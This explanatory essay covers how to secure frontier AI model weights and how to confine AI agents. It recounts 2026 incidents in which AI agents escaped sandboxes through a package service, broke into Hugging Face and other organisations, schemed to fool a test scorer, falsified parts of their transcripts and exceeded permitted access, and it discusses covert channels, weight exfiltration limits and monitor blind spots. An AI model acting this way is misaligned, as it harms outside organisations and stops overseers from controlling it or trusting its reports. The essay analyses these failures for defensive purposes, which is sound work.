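At SL5, training and much of the research take place on a completely isolated network. Armed guards protect it, nobody works on it alone, and staff regularly check the equipment for drill holes and swapped cables. The company writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source, and a dedicated team searches for zero-days that could affect the system. The company has to formally verify the most important hardware, whereas seL4's developers only assume that the hardware is correct.

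Serving customers is the hardest part, because a model on an isolated network can't answer them over the internet. RAND suggests putting the weights in a sealed device, like those that protect the most sensitive encryption keys. The device would answer questions and allow limited further training, but could not output the weights. RAND knew of no such device. Its designers would have to work out how multiple devices could share data during training, and how to stop an attacker from reconstructing the weights from the devices' answers.

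RAND therefore concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national-security community. Some of the work, such as redesigning data centres, could take years.

The upper security levels are based on the judgement of experts, who disagreed widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Even a company that met every SL5 requirement would not know how likely it was to withstand such an operation.

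### A terabyte through a narrow link

Weights take up a lot of space, so a company can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves. One of RAND's examples for SL3 is a server that lets researchers run any code on the weights but returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. If the weights take up one terabyte, copying them all would take

1,000,000,000,000 / 400,000 = 2,500,000 hours ≈ 285 years.

A thief doesn't need the full terabyte. If each weight takes up 16 bits, rounding it to 4 cuts the total to 250 gigabytes, and the model still works fairly well. RAND adds that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities, because many models consist of partly separate "experts". That would leave 62.5 gigabytes.

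| Outgoing data | 1,000 GB | 250 GB | 62.5 GB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second, with no special limit | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 400 KB an hour (SL3 example) | 285 years | 71 years | 18 years |
| 5% of the weights' size a year (SL4) | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 50 GB a month (SL5) | 20 months | 5 months | 5 weeks |

The three limits cover different things, though the highest level seems to have the loosest one. The SL3 example applies to one server, and the SL4 limit applies to every connection out of the location that holds the weights. The SL5 limit covers everything that leaves an isolated network, including drives and paper, and several people must approve each removal. Still, 50 gigabytes a month is too much for a one-terabyte model if those checks fail. The zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras studied ran for an average of 312 days before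 anyone disclosed the flaw, while this theft could take five weeks.

RAND's SL3 limits are also inconsistent for a model of this size. RAND suggests a total limit of 1% of the weights a year, or 10 gigabytes, but also a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 accounts, which would allow up to 600 gigabytes a year.

A zero-day cannot raise a transfer limit built into the hardware. Even an intruder who controls every computer inside has to wait for the data to get out, which gives the defenders time to notice him. But the limit can also interfere with ordinary business. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5% of the model's size per year allows about 1,600 bytes per second, or roughly 260 words of English, shared among all the customers that the installation serves. A popular service would need many installations. If each had its own 5% allowance, an attacker who controlled 20 of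 them could take a different twentieth from each and have the whole model within a year. The experts disagreed heatedly about these limits, with some calling them incredibly useful and others considering them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, as Williams did at Trenchant, or protect a second copy on a less secure server. It doesn't protect the know-how behind a model either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that an employee can give away some research ideas in a brief conversation.

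Another way around the limit is distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six Chinese companies had used distillation on an industrial scale to extract capabilities from American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The companies didn't need the weights, because developers were selling the answers they wanted. Developers can look for suspicious patterns of questions and limit how many each account can ask, but they still have to answer their customers.

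### Which attackers the companies plan for

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is unusually specific about which attackers its security should stop. The protections, which the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4, cover criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. They don't cover states that specifically target Anthropic with new attack chains or recruited insiders, nor roughly ten other groups that could build such chains with zero-days. The operators of Triangulation would therefore be out of scope. Anthropic also excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, which would rule out someone in a position like Williams's.

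Anthropic's reason was that it expected further testing to confirm that the model wouldn't make these attackers much more dangerous. That is plausible if the attacker is a state that already has its own weapons programmes and hackers. It is less convincing if the model is Mythos Preview, which came out eleven months later and can find zero-days faster than people can check them.

The protections include more than 100 controls, which Anthropic says primarily target sophisticated non-state attackers. An employee who needs access to the weights must get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Anthropic has also begun limiting outgoing data, which it expects will eventually make it very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed. It says it may one day have to move the weights to isolated networks.

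Other developers promise less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some had committed to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment on security. It judged that current protections may not be enough against sophisticated attackers. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* proposed 262 controls that companies could put in place within six to twelve months. This suggests RAND thinks many companies still haven't reached SL3, the level meant to stop criminals and insiders.

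### Work on the top level since 2024

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. Rob Joyce, the former NSA hacking chief, and security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

The draft largely avoids the problem of serving customers by concentrating on models that a laboratory uses for its own research. Such a model can run on an isolated network, where the weights stay in more restricted enclaves that run only code the laboratory has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to hold even if the other defences fail. Each enclave must fit in one building, and staff must carry any larger transfer between enclaves on encrypted drives. This might make it impossible to train one model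 across several sites.

The necessary chips don't exist yet either. Nvidia's Blackwell processors rely on a separate processor to help protect the data in their memory, and chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks on the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to press for changes now, because new hardware security features take years to develop.

### Is it worth the cost?

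Strict security slows research. Many common tools for debugging a model or studying its internals need full access to the weights, which RAND would forbid outside an isolated network. Some of RAND's experts wanted only a few dozen people to have access, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A company that accepts these limits may fall behind competitors that don't. The task force proposes starting early on what takes longest, such as buildings and chips, so that a laboratory can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This postpones much of the disruption, but the laboratory must still pay for the preparations.

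Another objection is that a stolen model soon goes out of date. This weakens the case for perfect security but strengthens the case for rate limits, because hardly anyone wants a model that takes five years to steal. A quick theft is more of a concern, because a model that finds flaws in old factory controllers will still find them after a better model comes out, and a thief could use a model that does AI research to build its successor.

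Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also reduce what a thief gains by stealing a closed model's weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says its Kimi K3 model still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some leading closed models at certain tasks. If a free model is only a few months behind a closed one, protecting the closed model's weights preserves its lead for only those months. That time could still be valuable if developers use it to fix the flaws their model finds. The gap may also be wider than it looks if a laboratory keeps its best model for its own research.

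The strongest objection is that no company can withstand a determined state by itself. Even the draft standard expresses doubt that private background checks are good enough, and no company can be expected to defend a data centre against an army. Governments could help by vetting staff, warning companies of particular threats and setting compulsory standards. RAND has studied how regulators enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries.

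An intelligence agency that helps a laboratory has a conflict of interest, because it may be keeping secret some flaws in the laboratory's firewalls and operating systems. The American review board could quietly help a few laboratories protect themselves without disclosing the flaws publicly. But the laboratories would have to trust the agency to tell them about everything that mattered, with no way to check. This help also wouldn't protect them from their own government, a problem RAND considers much harder in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic companies.

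## The 2026 agent incidents and the isolation of capable AI systems

Isolation prevents a running AI model from reaching other people's computers. It is a separate safeguard from protecting the model's weights against intruders. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Researchers have studied how to confine untrusted programs for more than fifty years.

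### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on confidential data without the data reaching the program's owner. Suppose a company rents a program to calculate its payroll. The program could write the salaries to a file that its owner can read, or send them to him in a message. It could also hide a salary in the last digits of its bill, or vary its speed in a pattern that the owner measures from another program on the same machine. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, because nobody intended the program's speed to be used for communication.

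A program that never called any other program couldn't leak anything, but Lampson thought such isolation "quite impractical", since even reading a file requires the operating system. He therefore let a confined program call another program that was either trustworthy or also confined. A trustworthy program has to block every possible leak, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously list them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

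Lampson suggested limiting how much data a covert channel can carry when closing it is impractical. Like RAND's limits on outgoing data, this protects large secrets much better than small ones. At one bit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250,000 years to leak, but a 16-character password (128 bits) would take about two minutes. An agent is harder to confine than the payroll program because it can also do damage by acting on outside systems, and it may need to send only a short command to do so.

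### What a sandbox relies on

OpenAI ran its agents' code in containers. A container has its own files and programs but shares the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let an agent escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and its isolation depends on the software that divides the hardware between virtual machines. With either design, the network filter has to block everything it should, and every service the agent can reach has to be secure.

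OpenAI's agents needed to install software, so the company gave them access to an internal package service, a commercial product that downloaded packages from the internet. This kept the containers from contacting the internet directly, but the agents could still call a service that did. By Lampson's rule, OpenAI had to be able to trust the service or confine it as well.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

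The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can write exploits. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may have been impossible.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they began leaving one another notes in the package service. They also exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data, where they found more zero-days. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

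Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

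The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about

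(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as any other.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same activity, but they decided not to stop the test. The package service failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

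Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI got a security alert on 19 July and connected the agents to the break-in the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack, locked away its weights, and paused some training of models meant for release.

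### The three organisations that Anthropic's models breached

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. At that rate, about one run in 23,500, 10,000 runs would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one break-in if the runs were independent.

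The models could reach the internet without a zero-day because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Once online, they used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

Each of the three models reacted differently to signs that its targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. It published malicious software online, which ran on 15 real systems before the site removed it. A newer research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic takes some encouragement from this, but cautions that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

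The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that the company temporarily halted training and reorganised to prevent further breaches.

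### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training. Its task was to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to a public chatbot.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's account of what went wrong. Monitoring detected the behaviour, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff weren't sure whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The procedure OpenAI had announced in August gave staff 30 minutes to either establish that a severe alert was false or pause the run.

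OpenAI abandoned training that model. It also paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing a different problem. Over the summer, its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites, in one case posting freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet.

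### Open doors and unknown flaws

| Cause | Example from 2026 | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown flaw | OpenAI's package service | Fewer services within reach, and independent layers of defence |
| Known flaw without a patch installed | Linux on an OpenAI machine, which agents took over on 19 July | Faster patching |
| Misconfiguration | Anthropic's open connection; OpenAI's network filter in September | Testing every route out before a run |
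| Permitted access | OpenAI's agents on government websites | Narrower permissions and clear instructions |

A verified kernel would not have blocked Anthropic's open internet connection, because it would have passed the traffic along as configured. Someone needed to check before the test whether the machine could reach the internet. Anthropic acknowledges that this check, or monitoring the runs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

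When an agent is allowed to use the internet, a stronger sandbox doesn't define what it may do there. In a hacking test run by Britain's AI Security Institute, the agents had internet access but no explicit rules on how to use it. OpenAI reports that one of its models reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. The institute thinks the missing rules may have contributed to this behavior. Clear rules are easy to add, but they work only if the model follows them.

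### The argument against relying on software isolation

Only the cases involving unknown flaws directly support the more general argument that software can't be trusted to confine a capable model:

1. Isolation runs on ordinary software.
2. That software has flaws its defenders don't know about.
3. A capable model can find some of them.
4. The model may have an occasion and a reason to use them.

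Therefore, software isolation alone can't be trusted.

OpenAI's isolation ran on ordinary software, but a laboratory could instead build the boundary on a verified kernel or put the model behind an air gap. The agent would still need compilers, browsers and other ordinary programs, which would have to stay inside the boundary. An air gap also wouldn't stop everything from leaving, because people will carry the model's results out and may run code it has written.

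It is hard to dispute that ordinary software has unknown flaws, and OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before agents got past it. A sandbox's boundary can be small, though, and AI can help find its flaws first, as it has helped curl's maintainers find flaws in curl. But the newest model most needs confining, so the laboratory has to either check the sandbox with older models, which may miss flaws that the new one can find, or run the new model before the check is finished.

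After July, it is also hard to deny that a model can find such flaws. But the agents had unusual help, because OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow, and they shared their discoveries with each other. Agents that reasoned longer were more likely to probe the sandbox and join in the messages. Limiting how long agents run and keeping them apart should therefore reduce the danger, though a more capable model may need less time and less help.

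The weakest premise is that a model will have a reason to attack its sandbox. Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked their models to hack something, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. On this view, laboratories should fix their instructions and impossible tasks before they worry about escapes.

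However, agents have also tried to get out during ordinary work. On 8 May an OpenAI agent that couldn't open the files it needed for a spreadsheet tried to break into the package service, and the September agent was only trying to identify a blogger. Wanting to finish a task was enough of a reason. Nor is a hundredfold reduction enough when a laboratory runs so many agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack infrastructure, reducing the rate a hundredfold still leaves

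20,000 × 0.05 / 100 = 10 agents.

In July a single agent started the main exchange of messages through which hundreds of others joined the attack.

The conclusion holds but is modest, because isolation doesn't have to last forever if someone notices the escape in time. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That monitoring, which was not running during the July tests, examines agents' actions and chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

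Fortune (2026) reports that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that a chain of thought doesn't always reveal a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company designs its training to minimise the chance of models learning to lie in their chain of thought. The record of an agent's actions may not be reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts to fool the scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors use. Both statements may be true if they refer to different records, but the safest record is one the agent cannot alter.

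### How far an agent resembles a state attacker

The July agents had many of the traits that make a state a dangerous attacker. They found zero-days in the systems of two companies and rarely gave up on a task, a persistence similar to the poking and waiting that Joyce described. They also worked in large numbers, with some looking for flaws, others looking for passwords, and one coordinating agent handing out hundreds of assignments. Like intelligence officers working from their own country, they did not risk arrest.

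A confined agent has one advantage over a foreign spy: it already runs code on the defender's machines, which makes it more like an insider. But it can't practise for years on its own copy of the sandbox unless somebody gives it the equipment and the time.

The main difference from an intelligence agency's attack is that the operator of an AI agent controls the agent's whole environment. The operator owns the hardware, can record every command, and can withhold a tool or switch everything off. It can also repeat an attack, which an agency's victim can't do. OpenAI, for example, put a model back into a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor.

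These advantages help only if the operator uses them. Anthropic had records of break-ins from April that nobody recognised until July, and OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June.

Restarting an agent also doesn't necessarily erase what it has learned. Lampson required a confined program to have no memory from one use to the next. But the agents that restored the messages on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while earlier agents were using the service in the same way. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour, which probably made it more likely to recur. On 19 July, agents on another model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. An operator who wants a fresh start therefore has to clean every shared service and check what the model learned in training.

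### What the laboratories propose

OpenAI's August plan starts by reducing connectivity. It bars high-risk work from reaching the internet directly or through another service, moves the agents' code from containers into virtual machines, and requires two separate layers of network isolation. The September agent still got out a few weeks later. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have stopped the agent, so the environment evidently had lacked the protection the plan called for.

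Separate hardware limits the damage when isolation fails, but only for the systems it is separated from. Anthropic ran the tests on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic but left the three outside organisations exposed through the open connection. Machines with no outside network link would have protected those organisations too. Staff could copy the software needed for hacking tests onto such machines beforehand, but offline machines are much less practical for training an agent to use live websites.

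Formal verification would be most useful for the small components that enforce the boundary, as in DARPA's helicopter. A verified kernel might have stopped the agents that exploited the Linux flaw on 19 July, but it wouldn't have fixed the package service. OpenAI plans instead to have its own models attack its research systems continuously. These attacks can reveal configuration mistakes that a proof of the kernel wouldn't cover.

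OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company now requires monitoring for all tool-using training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July. In September the slow part was stopping the run, and OpenAI is also developing tools to shut tests down quickly.

Another proposal is to require a safety case before training begins. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Requiring one before training makes sense because the September agent got out before anyone had released the model.

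OpenAI already had a safety case for that training run, based on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. Monitoring raised an alert, but staff didn't stop the run quickly. A better safety case would include evidence that a capable agent had tried every route out and failed, and would state how quickly staff can stop a run, based on drills. Writing the assumptions down still had some value, because OpenAI could tell which one had failed and paused its other work with the most capable models until it had checked them.
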